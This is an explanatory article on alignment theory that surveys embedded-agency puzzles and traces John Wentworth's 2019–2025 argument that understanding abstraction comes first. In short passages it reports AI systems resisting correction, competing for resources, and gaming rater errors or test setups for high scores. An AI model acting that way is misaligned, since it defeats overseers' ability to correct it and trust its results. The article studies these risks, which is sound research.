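# The claim that understanding abstraction will dissolve decision-theoretic alignment problems

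## Embedded agents, decision puzzles and abstraction

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend for them. Theoretical researchers in the field try to define what it means for a machine to choose well, or to improve itself without losing its purpose. They have collected puzzles in which the standard mathematics of rational choice gives a bad answer or none.

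Between 2019 and 2025 the alignment researcher John Wentworth, later with David Lorell, argued that alignment theory should first explain abstraction, meaning how a small model can keep what matters about a large world. On this view, the puzzles about choice and self-trust would then be easy to answer or would turn out not to matter. Most of these puzzles arise because a real agent is part of the world it acts on.

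### Agents outside and inside their world

In this literature an agent is anything that selects actions in pursuit of a goal. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two of them, Alexei and Emmy. (Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI and where much of the early work on these puzzles took place.)

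Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

The standard formal model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler environments count for more, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under these weights. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it is more powerful than any environment it considers, which causes problems when the world contains anything like AIXI. *Embedded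 Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) works through the case of two AIXI agents in one world. Each agent's environment includes the other agent, which is uncomputable, so the true environment is not among those the agent considers. Any proof of good performance that assumes the true environment is included no longer applies.

Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, as any real robot or person does. She differs from Alexei in four ways. No clean set of input and output channels separates her from her surroundings. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an exact model of it, let alone of every world she might be in. She can reason about and alter herself. Finally, she is made of the same stuff as everything else, so her parts can break, change or work against one another. Demski and Garrabrant call such a system an embedded agent. AIXI is a fairly complete theory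 of Alexei, and they want a comparable theory of Emmy, but none exists yet. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most direct way to repair AIXI, which is to have it explain its own actions by the same rules as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this version fails, but the paper's results were mixed.

Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties into four areas, with a warning that the areas overlap:

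- Decision theory concerns how an agent can pick the best action when its choice is just one more fact about the world.
- Embedded world-models concerns how an agent can hold useful beliefs about a world too large to fit in its head.
- Robust delegation concerns how an agent can build, or become, something more intelligent that still serves the original goals. The first agent decides exactly what the successor looks like, but the successor is the one with the intelligence.
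- Subsystem alignment concerns how to keep an agent's parts from pursuing ends of their own. An agent that wants to save the world might set up a process that cares only about making money, and the process might then propose profitable plans that wreck the world.

Most of what follows belongs to decision theory, world-models and delegation.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should take the ten, and Alexei would do so after comparing the two outcomes. An embedded agent that knows its own program, however, may be able to work out in advance which bill it will take. It then has to evaluate a counterfactual, which is what would happen if it took the bill it knows it will not choose.

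In probability theory, the probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it will not take the five, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

An agent that relies on logical proof can choose the worse option. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x dollars, and if I take the ten I get y dollars". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If the program found a proof of "if I take the five I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten I get 0 dollars", it would take the five and receive 5 dollars, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because the program would not have taken the ten, and standard logic counts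 an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true. The program can prove this, and Löb's theorem then guarantees that a proof of the statement itself exists. With enough time, the program finds that proof and takes the five.

This reasoning is logically valid, so further thought does not correct it. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. One obvious patch they consider is to make the agent slightly unsure of its own behavior, for instance because a cosmic ray might disturb its circuits. But then the agent imagines the other option only as something it would do while malfunctioning, and it may avoid a good action because malfunctions tend to end badly. Another patch is to have the agent occasionally act at random and learn from the results. This works in many cases, but the agent learns what happens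 when it takes an action unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it takes that action as a policy. For example, a security guard who steals once, on a random impulse that no interviewer could have foreseen, may get away with it, but a guard whose policy is to steal will not get the job if the interviewer is a good judge of character.

Anyone who reads the problem can see that the right choice is to take the ten dollars. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because the reader, like Alexei, views the problem from outside, with the agent already separated from the world. The example interests them because it is still unclear how to define what "would happen" from inside the situation, even when everything about it is known. They do not expect future machines to have trouble taking a ten-dollar bill.

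### Newcomb's problem

A second difficulty arises when something else in the world can predict what the agent will do. The classic case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which a transparent box A contains $1,000 and an opaque box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. If she is equally accurate about both choices, agents who take only box B receive $990,000 on average, and agents who take both receive $11,000.

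Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. The prediction has already been made, so the agent cannot change what is in box B, and taking box A as well adds $1,000 either way.

Evidential decision theory recommends taking only box B. It ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them, and leaving box A behind is strong evidence that box B is full.

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory also recommends taking only box B. It treats the choice as the output of a fixed decision procedure that the predictor has modeled, so the agent picks the output that would lead to the best result, counting its effect on the prediction.

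Yudkowsky and Soares explain the link between prediction and choice with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. When someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both show 7336 because they compute the same sum, even though neither influences the other. The predictor's model of the agent is related to the agent in roughly the same way.

Evidential and functional decision theory agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree when a correlation doesn't come from a model of the agent. In one example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Simple evidential decision theory advises against smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Functional decision theory, like causal decision theory, permits smoking because the lesion does not depend on any computation of what the agent will decide.

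Defenders of taking both boxes reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. One can always invent a predictor who pays whoever follows some silly rule, such as choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor pays for a predicted action, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can collect by predictably taking one box. This seems a fair answer to the charge that the game is rigged, but it does not show that a rational person should care about predictability once the boxes are filled. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21% chose one, compared with 39% and 31% of 1,071 philosophers overall.

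The story is less exotic for an embedded agent than it sounds, because a world much larger than the agent may well contain other things that reason as it does, such as a simulation of it or an exact copy, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Researchers call these decisions Newcomb-like problems. The difficulty in the five-and-ten problem is separating the agent from the world, whereas in a Newcomb-like problem several parts of the world resemble the agent, and a theory has to specify how many of them the agent's choice determines.

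### Logical uncertainty

So far the agent has known too much about itself, but usually it will know too little, because it cannot do every calculation relevant to its situation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer whose program is fully known. A person might still be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd and they have not worked it out. The person needs an observation to settle the first case but can settle the second by calculation alone. Researchers use the term "logical uncertainty" for not knowing the result of a computation whose inputs are all known.

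Standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts, because it assumes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of what it believes. One of the theory's rules is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Any statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

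A natural repair would be to start with rough guesses about mathematics and revise them whenever a proof turns up. Demski and Garrabrant report that, in general, the resulting beliefs swing back and forth and never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues found a partial solution that treats probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits with limited risk. It has many attractive long-run properties, but they describe it as impractical, and it is not by itself a method for choosing actions. Logical uncertainty also does not remove the five-and-ten problem, because an agent with limited powers of calculation can still come to know what it is about to do.

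### Reflection

Suppose a program has to decide whether to install a faster, more capable rewrite of itself. To decide well, it must reason about its own reasoning and goals and about those of its successor. This kind of reasoning is called reflection.

The program cannot check what the new version would do in every situation. If it could, it would already be as intelligent as the new version, and the rewrite would gain it nothing except perhaps speed. An agent therefore has to judge smarter successors in abstract terms. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper on the subject by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. People do something similar when they plan a drive through an unfamiliar city. They choose the route in advance and trust their later selves to handle the turns of the wheel.

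It is hard to justify this trust. In formal logic, an agent falls into contradiction if it argues that its own reasoning is sound and that its successor, which reasons the same way, must therefore be sound too. This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle. An agent that trusts its later selves for no reason can put a task off forever, always confident that it will do the task later. Researchers use the term "tiling agent" for one that avoids both failures and makes or approves successors that keep its key properties.

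The formal results mostly concern agents that act on proofs, and MIRI concedes that real systems are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on proof. Research on the question continues nonetheless. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies a program that must verify each proposed modification before adopting it, and relates the obstacles it finds to the earlier work on tiling.

### Abstraction

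Counterfactuals and reflection both depend on the agent's model of the world. Abstraction is relevant because any such model leaves out most of the world. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), Wentworth explains abstraction through everyday examples.

A physicist can ignore nearly everything about the enormous number of particles in a box of gas, keep a few summary figures such as their number and average energy, and still predict the pressure very precisely. A street map of New York is similar. It omits street widths, potholes, water mains and building fronts, but people can still use it to plan a route, or to find the distance from Times Square to the Metropolitan Museum by measuring the gap between the two symbols and applying the scale.

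Abstraction, then, means discarding information about a system while keeping what is needed to answer some class of questions about it. The class of questions matters. A street map is of little use to a crew that has to dig without hitting a water main; they need a second map, and some way of using the two together. Most abstractions are also inexact. "Tennis" covers a great many different afternoons, with some doubtful cases at the edge, yet a friend who hears that someone is off to play tennis can predict a fair amount about what will happen. (Wentworth and Lorell later gave one kind of abstraction a precise mathematical form, the natural latent.)

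An embedded agent has to use abstraction because it is smaller than its world and cannot hold a complete model of it, just as a sheet of paper cannot record the position of every atom in the streets of New York. The exception is a world so regular that a short description captures it perfectly, which Wentworth thinks is unlikely for most real systems. Demski and Garrabrant also say that an embedded agent needs high-level models, of tables and chairs rather than atoms, and they note that everything people value seems to exist only at that level. They list abstraction as one of many open problems. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* gives it priority over most of the others, arguing that an agent has to use its model to answer "what would happen if" questions, and that an agent that rebuilds its model needs some way to carry its goals over from the old one.

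### Why the puzzles seemed to matter for safe AI

MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), is the fullest early statement of the link to safety. Soares and Fallenstein expect AI systems to eventually exceed people in general reasoning. Since more resources help with almost any goal, such systems would by default have reasons to compete with people for them and to resist correction. They argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance about such a system. They cite a 2002 experiment in which an automated search meant to produce an oscillator turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features the designers thought relevant would not have revealed that solution.

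Soares and Fallenstein therefore also ask for a formal understanding of exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve and why this particular system should be expected to solve it. Work on the second question has to wait until the system exists, but work on the first can begin earlier, which they illustrate with chess. No computer can search the full tree of possible games, but without the idea of a tree of moves and replies, it would be hard to say why any practical shortcut should be trusted. That idea was far from obvious before Claude Shannon set it out in 1950.

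The puzzles are places where the equivalent idea is missing for agents in general. Soares and Fallenstein think that existing, flawed methods of counterfactual reasoning may well be powerful enough to support smarter-than-human systems, and that such systems could then act badly in systematic ways even with the right goals. They worry about reflection because a system might reach superhuman ability by rewriting itself, and the outcome would then depend on how well the first version judged its successors. Existing techniques might verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but they may not be enough to verify an AI commander that has to run a whole war. These arguments concern how much confidence anyone could have in a powerful system, and they leave open the possibility that people could build one without solving any of the puzzles.

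Five years later Demski and Garrabrant made a more cautious case. They worry that the basic concepts people use to think about agents fit Alexei but not Emmy, and that developers who still rely on those concepts will be poorly placed to understand what they have built. They do not imagine a future system causing a disaster because it is "bad at counterfactuals", and in most cases they decline to link a puzzle directly to a particular failure. They explicitly set aside the question of whether safe AI needs any particular insight of this kind, and they point out that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, without any such insight. On this account the puzzles are symptoms of a confusion about agency. A researcher could accept that diagnosis and still think the way to cure the confusion is to work on something other than the puzzles.

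## What the research plans claimed from 2019 to 2025

Wentworth took that position in August 2019 and restated his reasons in five annual plans, from 2021 to 2025. The wording changed a good deal, and people who discuss his view may mean any of three claims.

The prerequisite claim is that nobody can solve the problems of decision and reflection well without a theory of abstraction. The derivation claim is that solutions to those problems follow from such a theory with little further work. The unimportance claim is that any remaining decision puzzles will not matter for making AI safe.

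A person can hold one of these claims without the others. Arithmetic is a prerequisite for accounting, but someone who knows arithmetic still has to learn accounting. The leftover puzzles might be harmless for reasons unrelated to abstraction, for instance because capable AI systems choose well enough in practice.

### The 2019 post

*Embedded Agency via Abstraction* opens with the claim that the problems of embedded agents "mostly reduce to problems of abstraction" and that, once someone solves abstraction, solutions "will probably just drop out naturally". Wentworth adds that he wants to explain this intuition and is not trying to prove it.

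The body of the post is more cautious, to a degree that varies by problem. One problem is self-reference, which arises when a model is part of the world it describes. Here Wentworth repeats the derivation claim: he expects a solid theory of models that do not refer to themselves to supply the rules for models that do.

He claims only that new decision theories need a theory of abstraction first, because counterfactuals depend on the agent's model, and that the theory of abstraction can be developed without them. He thinks researchers can later add an account of how an agent should treat copies of itself, which is central to many Newcomb-like problems. He says a theory of embedded agency would probably help with this, but does not say the answer would follow automatically.

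Wentworth describes reflection as the same kind of problem "on hard mode". He proposes that researchers first build a theory of abstraction that covers an agent whose model includes itself, then ask what happens when the agent changes how it makes its models. He expects the theory to provide the tools for discussing that second question, which is a weaker claim than expecting it to provide the answers.

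He also concedes that some problems of self-modification do not inherently involve abstraction, such as an agent rewriting its code to run faster without changing what the code does, or an agent modifying its own decision theory. He thinks such problems are usually easier and that people should work on them, but that they are not the main route to a theory of embedded agency.

The second example poses a difficulty for the derivation claim. An agent that replaces its decision theory has to judge which decision theory is better, which is very close to the question philosophers debate when they discuss Newcomb's problem. If that question does not inherently involve abstraction, there is little reason to expect a theory of abstraction to answer it.

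The claim's plausibility also depends a lot on what counts as solving abstraction. Wentworth wants a computable theory that works with causal models, matches counterfactuals in the model to counterfactuals in the world, lets an agent recognize its own computations, and picks out other agents in the environment. Such a theory would already contain a fair amount of decision theory, so it would be less surprising if solutions to decision-theoretic problems followed from it. Much more would be left to derive if the theory only explained why a few numbers can summarize a gas.

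In the comments on the post, Demski argued for studying agents as things that learn over time. Wentworth replied that Demski had largely convinced him that robust delegation was important, but that he did not expect anyone to make significant progress on agents that improve over time until they understood an agent that takes in information and acts once. This is also a claim about the order of work, but here a theory of single decisions has to come first.

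### The plans of 2021 and 2022

In December 2021 Wentworth published *The Plan*, an account of his research priorities in question-and-answer form. He proposed to sort out the basic confusions about agency and then to build an AI that correctly learns human values and pursues them. Abstraction appears as "a common bottleneck" for a whole range of problems. His examples include:

- how to pick out a subsystem, such as an agent, inside a trained neural network;
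- whether an AI is likely to have notions of a tree or a car that match the human ones;
- how to state formally that people care about trees and cars and not about quantum fields;
- how to translate a network's internal concepts into terms that people can read.

The examples do not include counterfactuals, copies or self-trust. Wentworth expected that understanding abstraction would unblock him on these questions and on others he had not yet thought of. Calling something a bottleneck means that work cannot get past it, so this is the prerequisite claim, which he now applied to alignment as a whole.

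Wentworth's 2021 plan also needs more than abstraction to complete the theory. He calls abstraction the main foundational piece and expects "selection theorems" to cover most of the rest. These would be results about the kinds of structure that evolution or neural network training tends to produce. One such result might explain why both organisms and trained networks divide into modules. He also wants to repair the coherence theorems, the standard mathematical arguments for maximizing expected utility, which he considers incomplete. He describes this remaining work on the theory of choice as cleaning up.

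*The Plan* also contains a sharp criticism of the earlier work on decision and reflection. Wentworth remarks that nobody would choose MIRI's proof-based agents as the way to understand how a bacterium makes decisions. He has a similar complaint about tiling agents. To him, an agent that copies itself is a starting point for a model of evolution. A researcher could begin with perfect copies, then allow small errors in the copying, and compare the results with how real organisms evolve. MIRI had instead asked what one proof system could prove about its successor, which suits an AI that has to preserve certain guarantees while it rewrites itself. Wentworth thought the more general theory would be both easier to find and more useful. (Garrabrant disputed this account of MIRI's aims.)

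This comes closer than anything in the 2019 post to claiming that the problems are unimportant. If Wentworth is right, the Löbian obstacle might matter only for agents that rely on formal proof. But he objects to how MIRI posed the problem, and he still wants a theory of agents that make copies of themselves.

A year later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he returned to something like the derivation claim, now as a report on his own research. Once he had a decent working definition of abstraction, he wrote, "basically everything else about agent foundations is indeed way easier". (Agent foundations is the theoretical study of agents described in the previous section.) This is his strongest statement after 2019, although "easier" is a weaker claim than "drop out naturally". He gives no example of a decision or reflection problem that had become easier, so the remark is evidence of what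 he believed, but readers cannot check it against a worked case. The theoretical progress he describes concerns the mathematics of abstraction itself and its possible links to thermodynamics.

The same update introduced the language of robust bottlenecks because Wentworth had changed his mind about what to aim an AI at. He still regarded human values as the long-term target, but for early superhuman systems he now wanted to find out which of several targets an AI could naturally represent. One candidate was corrigibility, roughly accepting human correction. He explained that the change did not affect his daily work because abstraction was a bottleneck whichever target he chose.

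### The robust bottleneck

*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) is the fullest statement of Wentworth's position, and the later updates refer readers back to it. In it, Wentworth says he imagines many possible routes to safe AI and works on the subproblems that obstruct a large share of them, rather than trying to make any one plan happen. He reasons that those subproblems are also likely to obstruct routes he hasn't imagined. He compares this to trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940, when an engineer could not have known which design would succeed but could have been fairly sure of needing quick prototypes and some way to see the electric fields inside them.

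This is a different kind of argument from the one in 2019. It is about where to direct effort under uncertainty, and it would still hold if decades of work on decision theory remained after a theory of abstraction was finished. It depends on something like the prerequisite claim, but not on the derivation claim.

One of the routes he discusses at length is clearing up the confusion about embedded agency. He gives three problems on which he thinks abstraction is the obstacle:

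- **Tiling.** A tiling agent here is something like a bacterium that reliably makes copies of itself in a physical environment. Wentworth guesses that 80% of the problem is saying precisely what makes one thing a copy of another.
- **Pointing at the world.** A person who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy, but "the tree" is a concept in that person's model, and there is no general way to connect such concepts to things outside.
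- **Changes of model.** An agent may come to describe the world in quite different basic terms, and its concepts have to survive the change.

The 80% figure is the closest he comes in 2023 to making the derivation claim. However, the figure applies to recognizing a copy, and he does not discuss how an agent could justify trusting one. His examples include neither the five-and-ten problem nor Newcomb's problem.

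The medium-term goal of the 2023 plan is what Wentworth calls a "grand theorem". It would show that systems under selection pressure, such as brains and neural networks, tend to develop internal structures that match natural abstractions in their surroundings. A natural abstraction is a summary that many different minds would converge on because of how the world is structured. For embedded agency, he expected the theorem to explain what kinds of things a wide variety of minds would recognize as a copy, and to let researchers check the answer by looking inside trained networks.

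He then lists five problems to take up after the theorem: embedded tiling agents, agents that evolve, the apparent connection between agency and thermodynamics, corrigibility, and "reductive semantics", his term for a theory that would trace the meanings of words to patterns in the physical world. On thermodynamics, he hopes for results such as a minimum amount of information that an agent needs to learn a given concept.

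In 2019 Wentworth expected solutions to embedded agency problems to emerge as a by-product, but in 2023 he expected that tiling would still need work after he had the central result. His list does not include decision theory. He may have thought that the theorem would handle counterfactuals and copies along the way, or that nobody needed to handle them. He says the list is not comprehensive, so the omission doesn't show which he believed.

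*The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) is mostly about projects and prospects and does not revive the derivation claim. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth, speaking for himself and Lorell, calls natural abstraction "the most robust bottleneck" for plans that are not doomed for other reasons. He then sets out what they need to understand next. Some of the open questions are about the world:

- why so many technical diagrams, from circuits to dependency graphs, consist of boxes joined by lines;
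- which ways of representing a summary are natural;
- how to find high-level laws, such as the gas laws, from low-level behavior;
- how to generate realistic fine detail when only the summary is known.

Another is about minds, and asks how a trained network comes to represent the patterns in its environment.

None of these is a question about decision theory or reflection. That is not strong evidence that Wentworth had changed his mind, because he was listing obstacles to understanding abstraction, and he still counted embedded agency among the problems that understanding it would help with. The list is better evidence of how far the work had come. At the end of 2025 he and Lorell regarded natural latents as a major foothold and were still looking for the next one, and *Natural Latents* (2025) likewise presents its conditions as "a first step". Nobody could yet test the derivation claim,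 because it is about what would follow from a finished theory and no such theory existed.

Wentworth does not say outright in any of these posts that the decision-theoretic puzzles are unimportant. The evidence that he thinks so is that he put off the question of copies in 2019 and left decision theory out of his later lists. He might have written the same things if he thought the puzzles were important but could wait.

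### The stated chances of success

In *The Plan*, Wentworth gave his approach "better than a 50/50 chance" of working in time. His median estimate then was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, was 10 to 15 years away. Much of his optimism rested on a prediction that, within about five years, alignment researchers would go from having no agreed questions to having a general roadmap and a set of tools.

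The following year he was slightly more optimistic. He said he had privately guessed that the work would take eight years, about three for the core concepts and five for getting the theory to work in practice, and that progress was on schedule or a little ahead. He also saw signs that the field was converging. Garrabrant and Paul Christiano, another alignment theorist, had arrived at roughly the problem he was working on, and researchers who study the insides of neural networks seemed to be approaching it through experiments. He gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would be working mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

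The 2023 plan gives no probability of success for the whole approach. At the end of 2024, Wentworth put the probability of a good outcome at "definitely below 50% now", explaining that he had largely given up hope that the field would come together and speed up. He and Lorell now expected to do more of the work themselves. Earlier that year, they had estimated that they would have to become three to four times as productive to feel on track. Wentworth thought this was hard but plausible, because working with Lorell had already roughly tripled his output. He also thought their results far exceeded what he would have expected from two people in 2020.

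He now also gave two estimates of the time available. He expected AI that improves itself in two or three years if the newest reasoning models of that period could lead to it, and in about ten years otherwise. The 2025 update contains no new odds.

The 2021 figure is the chance of a plan working in time and the 2024 figure is the chance of things going well, so they measure slightly different things. Neither is the probability that a theory of abstraction would settle the decision puzzles. The reason Wentworth gave for the fall concerned other people's research, so the lower figure does not show that he had lost confidence in the theory.

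### A stronger version from Thane Ruthenis

Thane Ruthenis, who also works on agent foundations, made a bolder claim at the end of 2023 in *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors*. An agent perceives by reasoning backward from its observations to their causes, and plans by reasoning backward from the result it wants to the actions that would cause it. Ruthenis suggests that an ideal agent is therefore a kind of mirror of cause and effect, and that every mental function is the inverse of some process in the environment. If so, researchers could learn how agents work by studying the world.

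An exact mirror would have to be at least as big as the universe, and it would enter an endless regress whenever it tried to model itself or another agent that was modeling it. Real agents use approximations, and Ruthenis sees the study of natural abstractions as the search for the right theory of approximation. If the mirror idea is roughly correct, abstraction would be "the last major missing piece in agent foundations", with "smooth sailing" afterwards.

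Wentworth's 2021 and 2023 plans leave several theoretical problems for later. Ruthenis expected no further conceptual confusion, only well-defined technical problems that a large group of mathematicians and engineers could divide among themselves, though the problems were possibly very difficult. The target date for completing that stage was 2030. But the claim depends entirely on the mirror idea, and Ruthenis was openly unsure whether that idea was a real insight, a mistaken model or just a helpful way of thinking.

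Wentworth and Ruthenis also treat self-reference differently. In 2019 Wentworth thought that models which include themselves needed a separate theory, which he hoped to develop from the simpler case of models that do not. Ruthenis answers the paradoxes by saying that an agent does not have to model everything. This addresses the difficulty of modeling a large world, but it is less clear that it resolves the logical problem. The agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong even though it is reasoning only about two banknotes and its own short program, so leaving out the rest of the universe does not help it.

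In *Research Agenda*, published in September 2025, Ruthenis quoted the earlier forecast, which had included solid intermediate results by the end of that year. Ruthenis was "pretty satisfied" with how the forecast was turning out. The new agenda aims to build models of the world that stand on their own, and Ruthenis intends it for a future in which alignment is extremely hard and people get only one try.

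## The case for studying abstraction first

Wentworth has given several reasons for starting with abstraction, and a person can accept some and reject others. The reasons vary in how relevant they are to decision theory and self-trust.

### One obstacle on many routes

Wentworth's robust-bottleneck argument is that if a subproblem blocks many known plans for making AI safe, it probably blocks unknown plans too. Whether abstraction is such a subproblem depends on the examples, and the example he develops furthest in *The Plan − 2023 Version* has little to do with decision theory.

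The argument concerns interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work inside. The plan would be to find a network's internal concepts, choose one that describes what people want, and write it into the part of the network that directs its efforts. Researchers already have tools for small edits like this. With one technique, ROME, they look for simple components of a network's weights that seem to correspond to a particular concept or relation, and adjust them. Wentworth argues that such tools are unreliable because the components are polysemantic, meaning that each one helps represent several unrelated things.

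He blames the choice of units. Researchers have treated single neurons, or directions in the network's activity, as the natural units because these are easy to measure. He compares this to modeling a network as a decision tree and concluding from the tree's enormous size that the network is hopelessly complicated, when a decision tree was the wrong format. Ideally, researchers could use a theory of abstraction to discover the right units. They would also need the theory in order to state precisely which human concept they are translating into.

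He finds the same obstacle in approaches through embedded agency and through metaphilosophy (the question of how to do philosophy better).

The inference works only if these routes are a fair sample of the plans that might succeed. Wentworth agrees that understanding abstraction is not the obstacle for several popular plans, but he sets them aside because he expects them to fail for other reasons. One is "alignment by default", the idea that if many kinds of mind converge on the same concepts, ordinary training on human feedback might be enough to make a network pursue what people want. Wentworth gave this roughly a 10% chance of working. He expects the convergence, but he thinks human raters make systematic errors, so a network that learned to earn high ratings would also learn to exploit those errors. This plan needs natural abstractions to exist but doesn't need anyone to understand them,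 so someone who gave it a 60% chance would have much less reason to call abstraction a bottleneck.

"Understanding abstraction" may also not be a single problem. One reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. If concepts are like that, the various plans may be stuck on different problems that are all called "abstraction".

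Wentworth hopes otherwise because very general definitions have been found before. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio and makes the correlation between the radio signal and the internal signals zero. An adversary may still recover the secrets from more complicated statistical patterns. If the engineer instead makes the mutual information zero, no analysis of the radio signal will reveal anything about the internal signals. Mutual information, a definition from information theory, covers every case, and Wentworth wants an equally robust definition of abstraction.

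If the argument succeeds, it supports the prerequisite claim, though more clearly for interpretability than for the decision puzzles. It does not support the derivation claim, because a plan can still face other obstacles after researchers remove one.

### Describing agents that already exist

Wentworth came to alignment through biology and economics, and he thinks a theory of agents should describe existing agents before anyone uses it to design new ones. Biologists say that the bacterium E. coli gathers information, keeps a model of its surroundings and makes decisions, but their working models are equations with no term for a belief or a goal. In his 2019 post *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem*, he imagines a physical model of the cell that predicts the result of every experiment. Such a model should be enough to work out what the cell believes and wants, but nobody knows which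 equations to solve. He raises the same question about financial markets, a fully mapped human brain and a trained neural network. He therefore complains that MIRI's proof-based agents were the wrong place to start.

Markets provide the best example of what this approach can achieve. The coherence theorems imply, roughly, that an agent nobody can exploit through a series of trades must act as though it maximizes the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Financial markets generally have no utility function, even though they are very hard to exploit and so should have one according to the theorems.

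In Filan's interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth explained why a market can lack a utility function over its holdings. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will then swap one stock for the other depends on how they got there. If the trades along the way enriched someone who especially likes Apple, the market will value Apple more highly. A utility function over holdings would give the same rate whatever the history. The theorems that derive such a function had tacitly assumed that history makes no difference. Wentworth proposed treating such a system as a committee of agents instead of a single agent. Theorists who studied only idealized agents could easily have missed the problem.

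Filan asked whether a very powerful AI might be more like an ideal agent than like a bacterium, in which case theorists could study the ideal directly. Wentworth answered that he also wants to understand the ideal, as the limit that real agents approach, but that researchers have to study real agents for clues about what it looks like. Others in the field see less need to study real agents. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* defends an almost entirely mathematical method on the grounds that agency does not depend on what an agent is made of.

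The 2019 post compared agents to bacteria and said that such systems approximate Bayesian reasoning. One reader objected that Wentworth used "approximates" so loosely that it was deeply misleading. Wentworth replied that doubts of this kind come from treating the agent as a black box and watching only its behavior, and that once researchers can see the computation inside, they can check directly whether it contains a particular belief or preference.

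Bacteria also do not reason about their own reasoning, which is a more serious limitation for the decision puzzles. In *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment* (2018), Wentworth proposed that anyone with a method for aligning AI to human values should try it on a few E. coli cells under a microscope. A reader objected that people, unlike bacteria, can say which slightly wiser version of themselves they would trust, and that version could then choose a still wiser one. Wentworth accepted the difference but replied that researchers who cannot make sense of a single cell's values presumably cannot tell whether this chain of wiser selves would lead to a good result.

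He has compared the order of work on planned self-modification to the history of physics, in which Newton's theory of gravity had to come before general relativity. The comparison fits the prerequisite claim well but counts against the derivation claim, since general relativity took much more work after Newton.

The laws of physics do not mark out where an agent ends. A bacterium has a membrane, but nothing in physics makes that membrane the boundary of an agent. Calling one region the agent and the rest its environment is already an abstraction, and Wentworth thinks attempts to define an agent get stuck at this step. Filan pointed out that "agent" is also a word, yet nobody has to master the philosophy of language before studying agents. Wentworth partly agreed. Physicists defined force and mass precisely without a theory of abstraction, and he allowed that the same might be possible for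 agency. But he expected that route to be much slower, and mentioned that Shannon had spent ten years working out information theory. The case for studying abstraction first is then about speed, since researchers could reach a theory of agency without a theory of abstraction but would probably take longer.

### The pointers problem

People care about things like trees and friends. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth asks what it would mean for an AI to act on such preferences. He represents a person as a textbook decision-maker whose model of the world consists of variables X, linked by cause and effect. The person has a utility function u(X) and chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to the model.

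Most of the variables in X are latent, meaning the person infers them and never observes them directly. For example, the eye receives light, and the brain infers a tree. This makes it hard to say what the inputs to u are. They cannot be complete physical states of the world, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They cannot be the person's own estimates either, because someone who wants a friend to be happy would not settle for a convincing illusion of it. Some variables may also correspond to nothing at all, as when a person sincerely wants ghosts to be happy.

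An AI that confuses the estimates with what they estimate can go badly wrong. Suppose it shows people pictures from possible futures and asks for a ranking. Some of these futures contain a genocide in a remote country. People rank such a future low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but otherwise they don't notice the genocide. The AI may then wrongly conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

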